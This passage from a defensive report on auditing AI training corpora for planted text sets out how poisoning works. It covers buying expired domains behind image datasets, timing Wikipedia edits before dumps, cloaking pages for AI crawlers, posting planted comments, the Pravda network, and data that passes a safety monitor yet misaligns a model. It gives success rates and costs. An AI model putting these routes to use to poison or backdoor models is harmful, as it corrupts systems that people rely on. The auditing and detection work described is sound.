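The poisoned reviews lost 3.4 points only when the researchers added a perplexity filter, which the published pipelines leave out. But a perplexity filter would favour Poison Fountain, whose text looks more predictable than real web pages, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42 for FineWeb. A filter that helps against one kind of planted text can therefore slightly favour another, as we would expect from the argument about hidden assumptions. Screening for dangerous content has a similar weakness. Balcells Obeso,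 Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model.

An obvious alternative is to have a language model read each document for errors. The researchers gave six models the same definitions and examples as the human annotators and measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators scored 0.92 among themselves, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels. GPT-5.4-mini found defects in 64.6% of documents, close to the humans' 68.0%, but many of them were different documents, so the similar rates overstate how well it did. The models had most trouble with broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can often spot only by following the whole document.

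Still, having a mediocre model read the documents provides much better evidence than the filters do. Kimi-K2, the best of the six models, flagged 59.6% of documents and classified about 80% of all documents correctly. Those figures imply that it cleared about 21% of the defective documents and 82% of the sound ones. A clean verdict from Kimi-K2 would reduce the odds of a defect to about 26% of what they were before. Stronger models would presumably do better.

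The difficulty is false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, Kimi-K2 would flag 1.8 billion documents in the invented corpus even if none of them had defects. A simpler check that compared names in code with a list of known names wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine ones. Finding a real defect also doesn't show that anybody planted it.

### What filters and logs do rule out

The filters were much better at removing text from crawler traps. Pages from Iocaine and the maze program Nepenthes passed the three pipelines at rates between 0% and 6.7%. If a page passes FineWeb, the odds that it came from Nepenthes rather than being an ordinary English page fall to about a fifth of what they were.

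Filters do not reliably remove meaningless text, however. Another trap, built by a blogger, also produced meaningless text, yet 69.1% of its archived pages survived FineWeb's filters and 63.6% survived C4's. When the researchers rebuilt its page format with their own text, changing a single formatting property cut survival under FineWeb from 91.9% to 16.4%, although the words were equally meaningless both times. C4 rejected about half of the rebuilt pages because the text, generated by a program trained on Darwin, mentioned sexual selection and so triggered C4's list of blocked words.

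Deduplication was more useful against the blogger's trap, which served the same few pages under many addresses. Common Crawl's 179 captures of it contained only 55 distinct documents. Deduplication won't work against Poison Fountain, which generates a new document for each request.

A developer could use stricter filters, but these can discard genuine text almost as often as poisoned text. DCLM kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain text (a single document), 0.2% of the real documentation, and 1.2% of a FineWeb sample that had already passed another pipeline's filters. Surviving such a pipeline is weak evidence that a document is genuine, because so little text of any kind survives.

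Strict filtering still makes poisoning harder, because an attacker has to get more documents captured for the same number to reach training. Souly and colleagues found that this number matters more than the planted documents' share of the training data. At DCLM's survival rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have to get about 250,000 documents captured for 250 to reach training, compared with about 490 under C4. That is a substantial obstacle, but it requires the developer to discard nearly 99% of the text that FineWeb had accepted. It also depends on the survival rate staying at 0.1%, a figure that comes from text nobody had tailored to DCLM.

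The log is useful because it can rule out tampering after the pages arrived. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% chance that somebody planted text upstream, a 10% chance that an insider added it within the pipeline, and an 80% chance that there is no planted text. (These numbers are invented and, for simplicity, exclude the possibility of both.) Suppose also that the hashes and outside commitments would expose an insider 99% of the time, but upstream planting never affects whether the log is clean.

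| Possibility | Chance before | Chance of a clean log | Chance after a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted upstream | 10% | 100% | 11.1% |
| Added by an insider | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| No planted text | 80% | 100% | 88.8% |

The clean log is useful because it lowers the total chance of planted text from 20% to 11.2%. All of that drop comes from nearly ruling out the insider. The chance of upstream planting rises slightly, because the same 10% is now part of a smaller total. A client who hears only that the risk has almost halved could wrongly conclude that the web pages are safer than before.

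An auditor can also use this result to decide where to look next, searching the log by address and date. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that developers watch online communities for disclosures of poisoning tools and crawler traps. Reddit users had named eight addresses as sources of such output, and the researchers found output from three of them in Common Crawl. With a complete log, an auditor can search 9 billion web documents for a disclosed address in a single pass, much as the researchers did when they traced the maze page in FineWeb to its capture. This search finds only operators whose addresses have become public, and the tools' own developers ran all three sources found in Common Crawl.

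## Checking whether sources changed around the time of collection

A crawler can accurately copy a page that almost no human ever saw. A new owner may have bought the domain and replaced its content, a vandal may have rewritten the page an hour earlier, or the site may send crawlers different text than it sends people. In each case, the archive record has the correct address, time and hash. To notice the problem, the auditor has to compare the copy with what the same address served at other times or to other visitors.

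### Address lists and expired domains

Some datasets contain a list of web addresses instead of content. Storing billions of images is expensive, and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainer publishes each image's address with a caption or label. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainer approved the list. Meanwhile, some owners stop paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy an expired name and choose what its old addresses return.

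In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each dataset were on expired domains, and the oldest datasets had the highest shares. For $60, somebody could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million captioned images. Even a new dataset can be out of date. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and on the day it was released, somebody could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

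The team tested the effect by training a model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M, and never served anyone a poisoned image. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions alone. The model misclassified the chosen image for 60% of the targets. In a second test, the same number of replacements made a safety filter treat a harmless image as obscene about 90% of the time.

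They also bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request for an image with a "not found" error, and logged who made each request. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

To check whether anybody had already done this, the team looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images. Among its domains with more than ten images, three looked suspicious. One belonged to a reseller who was showing advertisements, and the other two still had their original owners, whose registrations had briefly lapsed. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The team examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved and found nothing malicious. This is evidence against large campaigns but not small ones,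 because by the rule of three, 3,000 clean domains drawn at random would still allow for as many as about 4,200 malicious ones.

Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks, which seems the more important point for an auditor.

A text corpus is less exposed if the developer downloads stored text, because a domain's new owner can't change pages already in Common Crawl or FineWeb, only what later crawls collect. The risk is greater for the 0.6 billion inherited or bought documents in the invented corpus, because some may have arrived as lists of web addresses. If all of them had, 0.01% would be 60,000 documents, or 240 times the strict target. The auditor should ask whether each supplier delivered content or addresses.

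### What checking hashes costs

A maintainer can protect a list of web addresses by publishing a hash of each file, so that download software can discard any file that has changed. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Conceptual Captions. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed because sites resized or re-encoded them. Strict checking would catch every malicious replacement, but it would also discard 62% of the images still available.

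A perceptual hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly, so it would keep more of the dataset. But people can alter an image substantially without changing its perceptual hash, so it gives little protection against a deliberate attack.

An auditor can avoid this choice by treating a failed match as a reason to look further. The search for real attacks did this, and also requiring that a domain have a new owner left only three domains to investigate by hand. The developer could then keep most of the changed images and drop those from domains with new owners. This would miss images replaced by a hacker or by the existing owner.

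Since the study, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets have published SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. The hashes for LAION-400M are optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI, still says that protecting web-scale datasets "will need to become a priority".

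Published hashes also don't help if nobody checks them. Two of the older datasets, both of faces, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. The auditor should ask for the downloader's settings and its list of rejected files. If a developer downloaded files from a five-year-old list and the log shows no rejections, the check was almost certainly off.

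### Edits just before a Wikipedia snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers usually train on a periodic copy of it, known as a dump. A bad edit that is live when the software copies an article stays in that dump, even if it is removed from the site soon after.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the risk from public records, without editing any articles. At the time, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying took nearly a day and followed a fixed order, so the team could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. They also found that about 32% of the edits volunteers had undone over 18 months had lasted more than an hour. From these two findings, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

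The 6.5% figure means that one well-timed bad edit to a typical article had about a one in 15 chance of getting into the dump, not that 6.5% of articles contained planted text. The estimate is cautious because it allows only one attempt per article. But Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, so nobody could realistically have planted text in 6.5% of the encyclopedia. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the rate reached 25.3% in one. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so an auditor of a multilingual corpus should check them early.

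Wikimedia could make the timing harder to exploit, with little extra work, by copying articles in random order. Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and volunteers need 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit. The chance of copying the article during those 2.5 hours is 2.5/24, or about 10.4%, so random order protects about 89.6% of articles. This calculation assumes that the vandal doesn't put the edit back.

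The other defence is to wait before releasing the dump and apply any corrections made in the meantime. Volunteers would undo 90% of bad edits before release if Wikimedia waited a day, compared with 50% if it waited five minutes. Trusted moderators would need to approve the late corrections, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to remove good text. A day's delay hardly matters to a developer who will spend months preparing a corpus.

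Neither defence does much about the one bad edit in ten that lasts longer than a day. All these figures also cover only edits that somebody eventually noticed and undid, so they leave out false sentences that nobody has ever questioned.

### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the study came out. The foundation has since rebuilt its export system, though mainly for reliability, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. Dumps now come out once a month. The foundation decided in January 2026 to stop producing mid-month dumps, publish the new exports and phase out some of the old files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026).

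The new exports draw on a table of current page revisions that, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, is updated daily, so the old timing estimates probably don't apply to them. Wikimedia's engineers also added SHA-256 hashes (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025), but these can't reveal a bad edit made before the export. The monthly schedule is still predictable, and none of these changes gives volunteers more time to undo vandalism before the export.

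Some developers may still be using the old system. When users asked about a popular file that contains articles but not discussion pages, a Wikimedia engineer said there was no plan to remove it from the old system. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, also uses Kaggle to publish a separate dataset of English and French articles for machine learning. As with FineWeb, the log should therefore identify the exact file, not just "Wikipedia, March 2026".

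With that information, the auditor can apply the waiting period after the fact. Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* include a monthly history of edits that marks which revisions somebody later undid. Software can look up the revision the corpus used for each article and flag those that were undone soon after the dump. The developer can then substitute a later revision that lasted, without deciding whether the original edit was poisoning, a joke or an honest mistake.

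Some revisions won't match because of faults in Wikimedia's own data. Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists duplicate page titles and problems with the accuracy of reconciliation, the process that finds and repairs missing or mismatched revisions. The auditor should check a mismatch against the article's public edit history before suspecting anyone.

### Pages served only to crawlers

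Most websites keep no public edit history, and some use cloaking, which means showing crawlers different content from what people see. Cloaking began as a way to fool search engines. A site can recognise a crawler by the name it declares, its network address or the behaviour of its software.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often sites respond differently to AI systems. In October 2026, they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites as an ordinary Chrome browser and under other names, including CCBot, the name of Common Crawl's crawler. The requests in the main test differed only in the declared name. About a quarter of the sites (25.3%) refused CCBot, and another 3.9% sent it different content.

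To measure the second figure, the team had to account for news pages and advertisements that change between any two visits. When they compared two visits by the same browser without adjusting for this, 7.2% of sites appeared to differ, almost as many as for the AI names (7.7% to 8.9%). They therefore visited each page three times as a browser to learn how much it changed by itself, and counted only larger differences. With this adjustment, the browser comparison flagged 0.9% of sites. The method still found 97% of the differences the researchers had planted on test pages.

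Few of the differences were aimed at AI. A research bot with an invented name got different content on 2.9% of sites, usually a shorter or simpler page, so only about one percentage point of CCBot's rate appears specific to CCBot. After reading the suspicious passages, the researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy. Two offered documentation to coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers.

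The fourth was a major news publisher that included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to every AI crawler, but not in the version for browsers and Google's crawler. The publisher is almost certainly *Time*. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported in July 2026 that the magazine had begun adding sponsored questions and answers to text-only pages for AI agents, with Ally Bank among the first buyers. Jonah Goodhart, whose company Mobian produces the ads, told Digiday that "maybe it's more important to influence the agent than even the human". The trade press hadn't explained how the system worked, so Lane (2026) investigated it for *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* by sending live requests to the site.

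*Time* labels these ads as sponsored, and the buyers mainly want to influence what agents tell people who ask about a product, which is different from secretly poisoning a model. But the site sent the ads to requests that used CCBot's name, so Common Crawl may have stored them, and a developer's text extractor could drop the label and keep the ad text. Four of 4,705 sites is a small share, but a single large publisher can easily have more than 250 pages.

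Crawler traps such as Iocaine are a less polite example, because people visiting the same site see its normal pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 4,353 distinct documents of this kind in Common Crawl from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. They made up 88.5% of all the output from such tools that the researchers found in the archive. No Reddit post in the study had named either site, so an auditor who searched only for disclosed addresses would have missed most of the material. (Quality filters would have removed nearly all of it, as they do with other Iocaine pages.)

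Most text written for AI systems is visible to ordinary visitors. Chen and colleagues searched for wording such as instructions to an AI assistant and found it on 77 sites, 76 of which showed the same text to browsers. Comparing the two versions would reveal no difference on those 76 sites.

An auditor who repeats this test will get many refusals that aren't caused by cloaking. Sites often refuse requests made under a crawler's name when they can't verify the name. Anthropic's real page-fetching tool retrieved 77% of the pages that the researchers were refused when they imitated it. The software also affects refusals, since 10.4% of sites that accepted a full browser refused a simpler program that identified itself as Chrome. The auditor should therefore change one thing at a time, first the name, then the software, then the network.

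An auditor who imitates a crawler can also miss altered pages, because a site could serve them only to the crawler's genuine network addresses, which an outside auditor can't use. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their figures for altered content as a lower bound on this kind of cloaking.

### Putting the comparisons together

The invented corpus has 9 billion web documents, too many to compare by hand. But changes of ownership and cloaking usually affect whole sites, so it is practical to start with a list of domains. Carlini and colleagues limited themselves to 500 domain lookups per second. At that rate, checking which of LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains had expired would take about three hours.

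An expired domain is only a warning about future downloads. To find past changes of owner, the auditor should compare registration dates in the public whois records with the dates in the log. For a crawled page, a new owner matters only if they took over before the capture. For an address list, the important period runs from the maintainer's approval of the list to the developer's download.

The auditor then compares captures of the same page. Common Crawl's neighbouring snapshots are the easiest to use, but a copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is better evidence because a different organisation collected it. Archives sometimes import each other's files, so the auditor should confirm that the second copy came from a separate visit. Hashes differ whenever a date or advertisement changes, so the auditor should compare the extracted text instead.

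Suppose Common Crawl's copy of the orchard's pruning page, captured on 2 March 2024, includes a paragraph recommending one brand of sealant. The auditor could learn a good deal from other copies:

| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Wayback Machine copies from January and May 2024 lack the paragraph | Somebody changed the page briefly, or the site treated the crawlers differently |
| The domain was re-registered in December 2023, and older copies are about another subject | A new owner wrote the page |
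| Today, a request as CCBot gets the paragraph but a browser doesn't | The site shows it only to some crawlers |
| Every copy has the paragraph, and so does today's page | The text has been stable and public, which doesn't show why someone wrote it |

Two archives may agree because the site sends the same altered page to every crawler. Visiting the site as a browser would reveal this only if the site still does it, so an auditor who finds no difference in 2026 can't rule out that the site treated crawlers differently in 2024.

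The best time for that comparison is therefore during collection. A developer that runs its own crawler can request a sample of pages twice, once under the crawler's name and once as an ordinary browser, and save both copies in the log. Because the requests come from the crawler's real network, they can reveal pages that an outside auditor would never receive. The developer should add a second browser visit to measure normal changes, and repeat any suspicious comparison a few days later. When Chen and colleagues repeated their comparisons, 90% of the pages altered for AI crawler names still differed, compared with 5 of the 41 false alarms found by comparing two browser visits.

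How the developer chooses the sample makes a large difference. Even a million random pages would probably miss 250 planted documents all on one site. Taking one page from every site would include that site. If the site cloaked all its pages, as *Time* appeared to do on the three that Chen and colleagues tried, that one page would be enough to reveal the cloaking.

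## Finding text planted through many coordinated sources

Sampling one page from every site would catch a single site that cloaks 250 pages, but not 250 planted pages spread across 250 sites that show everybody the same text. Each page would have its own address, capture time and hash, and each site could have a stable owner. Somebody has to compare the sites with each other to notice that one author wrote all 250 pages.

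Deduplication compares documents only by their wording, so it usually misses a thorough paraphrase. It also misses a short comment pasted word for word under 250 different articles, because the rest of each page is different.

The repetition can even look like corroboration, but agreement between sources is good evidence only if they reached the same conclusion separately. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about everybody, and two copy from another source that makes several mistakes. A majority vote gets three scientists wrong, because each of those mistakes receives three votes. Without the two copiers, the vote is right about four scientists and tied on the fifth.

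### Comments on other people's pages

Someone planting text doesn't need to own any websites, because many sites let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments would reach a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from one Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3.

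| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filtering steps together pass 5.5% of pages, so the estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

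The 0.13% figure is a share of all crawled pages, most of which have no comments. For a comment that has been successfully posted, the rate is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. At that rate, planting 250 documents would take about 6,300 posted comments, while the 0.13% figure implies attempts on about 190,000 pages. An auditor should be clear about whether an estimate refers to posted comments or to all crawled pages.

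Other assumptions probably make the estimate too high. The team posted nothing on live sites, to avoid harming them, so no planted comment had to get past a live site's spam filter or moderator. All their test comments went through on sites they ran themselves, but those sites allowed anonymous comments. In the paper's breakdown of comment platforms, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages (23%) accepted comments without an account. (The breakdown must come from a larger sample, since it lists twice as many comment pages as the main scan had pages in total.) Counting only pages that don't require an account would reduce the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. If moderators then deleted nine comments in ten (an illustrative figure, not one from the paper), about 0.003% would remain. The estimate also assumes that the crawler returns while the comment is still up.

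The evidence on filtering looks stronger, at least for this one pipeline. Pages with their real comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not far from 5.5%. The team also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the comments didn't survive significantly more often. That makes sense, because the filters score whole pages and a 37-word comment hardly changes the score of a long article. An auditor can therefore learn very little about the comments from the scores in a pipeline log.

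Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But the Wikipedia figure is a share of the finished corpus, while 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, and the filters remove most ordinary pages too. If comment pages survive filtering about as often as other pages, documents with comment text would make up about 2.4% of the finished web data, or roughly 220 million documents in the invented corpus. In that respect the comparison understates how much text strangers can reach. It also overstates the danger, because the Wikipedia articles are already in the corpus, whereas planted text would reach 0.13% only if somebody planted a comment on every page that carries comments.

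The paper suggests that text extractors should treat comments separately from the main text. This would help an auditor if the log marked which passages came from comments. Software could then compare comments with each other and easily find one pasted under 250 articles.

Advertisements didn't work as a route for planted text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts. Most advertisements appeared inside sealed frames that an extractor can't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers insert themselves, so it doesn't rule out planting text like the bank's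 sponsored passages in *Time*.

Rewriting text with a language model doesn't solve the problem either, since about two-thirds of planted claims survive it. It is a decent defence against crude backdoors. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase pages, the trigger phrase survived in only 6.7% of them. But rewriting usually preserves planted opinions while removing the shared wording an auditor could have searched for.

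### The Pravda network

The best-known real case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and identified more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* explains that the sites republish Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers, and produce no original content. Few people read them. The German broadcaster DW cites about 1,000 visitors a month for some of the sites, compared with 14.4 million visits for the state channel RT. The low traffic is one reason many researchers think the sites are intended for software.

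Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Their company, NewsGuard, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2%, and gave an inconclusive answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

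Later studies mostly found smaller effects. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up claims the chatbots repeated with claims they debunked. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with the breakdown above, which separates the two. Their own study is small, since 416 answers to 13 prompts are much less informative than answers to 416 different prompts.

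*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a far larger test, published in December. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. A less reassuring study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), tested claims from a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

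| Study | Size of the test | Answers that supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories, ten chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% |
| Demos, via InternetUA | Five models, 3,000 answers | About 17% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% |

The questions probably explain much of the spread. Alyukov and colleagues found that almost all the links to Pravda sites came from prompts about very specific details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. They blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have written little about, and conclude there is little evidence of deliberate manipulation. But planting would also work best on topics that nobody else covers, so the result fits both explanations. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could create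 a data void on purpose.

A corpus can also have data voids that the live web doesn't. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking of crawlers by news sites may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content. The Pravda sites, by contrast, publish directories that help crawlers find all their pages.

### Text learned in training and text found while answering

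None of these chatbot tests can establish what was in the training data. A chatbot may repeat a claim because the model learned it in training or because the chatbot found it in a web search while answering. A link to a Pravda site in the answer suggests the claim came from a search. The difference matters because a developer can block a site from search results in an afternoon but may have to retrain the model to remove what it has learned.

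The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found direct evidence about training data by searching Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), counts about 40,000 archived pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is 160 times the strict detection target, though the target comes from experiments with backdoors rather than political opinions. Filtering would reduce the number to about 13,000 pages with FineWeb's filters and fewer than 400 with DCLM's, if the pages survived at the same rates as ordinary English captures in the tests described earlier.

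It is still unknown whether any model has learned from these pages. DFRLab tested for memorised text by giving a model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued word for word. The only suitable large model was Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. It did reproduce an RT article about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had captured at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 captures. So a page in the archive doesn't necessarily end up in a model, and DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers goes further than its evidence.

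Once researchers have published a list of a network's sites, removing them is easy. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a filter that drops domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Such a list doesn't cover pages elsewhere that repeat the network's claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to its sites in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users add to each other's posts.

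A carelessly compiled domain list also matches unrelated sites. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, checked 306 "Pravda" domains against 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents and found nearly 2 million matches for 2024 alone. But the matches go back to 2013, and two-thirds are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Both countries have long-established newspapers with *Pravda* in their names, which probably account for many of the matches. In a footnote, Brandizzi classifies only about 2.68% of the matched documents as hardcore propaganda.

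### State-scripted text on ordinary sites

The clearest evidence for looking beyond site lists comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched by text instead of by site. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset derived largely from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long sequences of words with either set.

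They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news domains, so a developer who blocked all those domains would still have kept about 2.7 million matches. For some political leaders and institutions, nearly a quarter of the documents that mentioned them matched.

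Unlike the chatbot tests, this study also provides evidence that models learned state media text during training. When given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Messing, a co-author, later found higher rates in newer models.

This isn't necessarily poisoning, because the government may have written the scripts for human readers, long before anyone trained chatbots on them. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional. The same method would also work on deliberately planted text, as long as the auditor has examples to match. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state-media articles to match against. No such collection exists for most other campaigns, so the auditor has to start from the corpus itself.

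### Searching the whole corpus

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built two tools for this kind of work and tried them on ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes, close to the 40 terabytes of text in the invented corpus. One tool counts things across the whole collection, such as documents per domain, document lengths and duplicates. The other is a search index that returns every document containing a given phrase or combination of words. The counting ran on a single machine with 224 processors.

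Simple counts can reveal duplicated and templated text. About half the documents in RedPajama, a well-known public corpus, were duplicates. Unusual spikes in the number of documents of one length often came from pages generated from a template. An auditor can count documents by length in the invented corpus and read a few from each spike.

But a coordinated campaign may not show up in any of these counts. Elazar and colleagues find duplicates by exact hash, so changing one word is enough to avoid a match. Counting documents by domain exposes large contributors, such as google.com, with more than 5% of one corpus, but won't expose 400 sites with three pages each. Domain counts also require web addresses, which only five of the ten corpora had.

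The search tool is more useful if the auditor knows what to look for. People usually plant claims about something with a name, such as a product, a politician or a software package. The auditor can count mentions of each name in successive Common Crawl snapshots and investigate any name whose count suddenly rises. A search for that name then returns the documents that mention it, including those that paraphrase the claim. Claims without a distinctive name are harder to find, because the software has to group sentences by meaning and will make more mistakes.

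### Counting independent origins

Having found all the documents that make a claim, the auditor has to work out how many separate origins they have. Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying. Suppose two sites are each right with probability A, and there are n equally likely ways of being wrong. In the model that Dong and colleagues use, the chance that both make the same mistake is

(1 − A)²/n if they work independently, and

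c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/n if one copies a share c of its facts from the other.

With A = 0.9, n = 50 and c = 0.8, the chance of a shared mistake is 0.0002 if the two sites are independent and 0.08 if one copies from the other, which makes it about 400 times more likely with copying. For a shared correct fact, the chances are 0.81 and 0.88, a ratio of only 1.09, because accurate sites agree with each other anyway. In a worked example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), where the sources are usually wrong, a shared mistake is still about 49 times more likely with copying.

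*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method doesn't work when sites copy from a good source, because there are no mistakes to share. It also needs someone to know which statements are false. For political opinions, the auditor can use small details instead, such as a misspelt name, a wrong date or a dead link.

Other kinds of evidence help when the text has no such details, but each has innocent explanations:

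| What the sites share | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Corpus search | It is true and widely known |
| Wording or mistakes | Extracted text and deduplication signatures | A press release or news agency |
| Publication time | Dates on pages, site directories, successive snapshots | Everybody reported the same event |
| Hosting | Server addresses in the archive records | Large hosts serve many unrelated customers |
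| Ownership | Registration records, advertising accounts in the HTML | A newspaper chain |

Two kinds of evidence linking sites are much stronger than one. *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (2023) describes two Russian sites, WarOnFakes and Reliable Russian News, that investigators connected through both reused articles and hosting. Shared hosting alone should never be enough to group sites. If an auditor merges site A with site B because of their host, and site B with site C because of a quotation, unrelated sites can end up in one large group.

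Suppose a search of the example corpus finds 400 sites claiming that one brand of pruning sealant halves the rate of canker, a disease of apple trees. At first, the auditor treats each site as a possible origin of the claim.

| Evidence | What the auditor finds | Possible origins left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 400 sites make the claim | 400 |
| Wording | 210 sites carry nearly the same article | 191 |
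| A shared mistake | 130 sites word the claim differently but all place the trial in a town that doesn't exist | 62 |
| Ownership and hosting | 38 more sites share an advertising account and a server with those 130 | 24 |
| Citations | The last 22 sites all link to the same university trial | 3 |

The 210 sites are local newspapers that printed a news agency's story. Another 168 belong to one operator, and 22 are gardening blogs whose writers had read the trial. If the agency's reporter also relied on the trial, the claim has only two origins, the trial and the operator. Even if the sealant works, a reader who saw the claim on 400 sites would have greatly overestimated the strength of the evidence.

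At three pages per site, the operator's 168 sites would contribute 504 documents, twice the strict target, even though no single site looks important. The auditor should next search for everything else those sites published, because someone who built 168 sites probably used them for more than one claim.

The count may still be too high. An operator who avoids repeating mistakes across sites, spreads out the publication dates and pays for separate hosting would look like many independent authors. The auditor should therefore report reducing 400 sites to three origins, without claiming that the three are independent.

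### Syndicated news and other false alarms

Syndicated news, in which many outlets print one agency's story, triggers nearly every signal in the table. The same text appears on hundreds of sites within minutes, and a newspaper chain may own and host many of them. Counting the story as one origin is correct, because 210 newspapers that print one report haven't each checked it. Calling the story planted, however, would be a false alarm.

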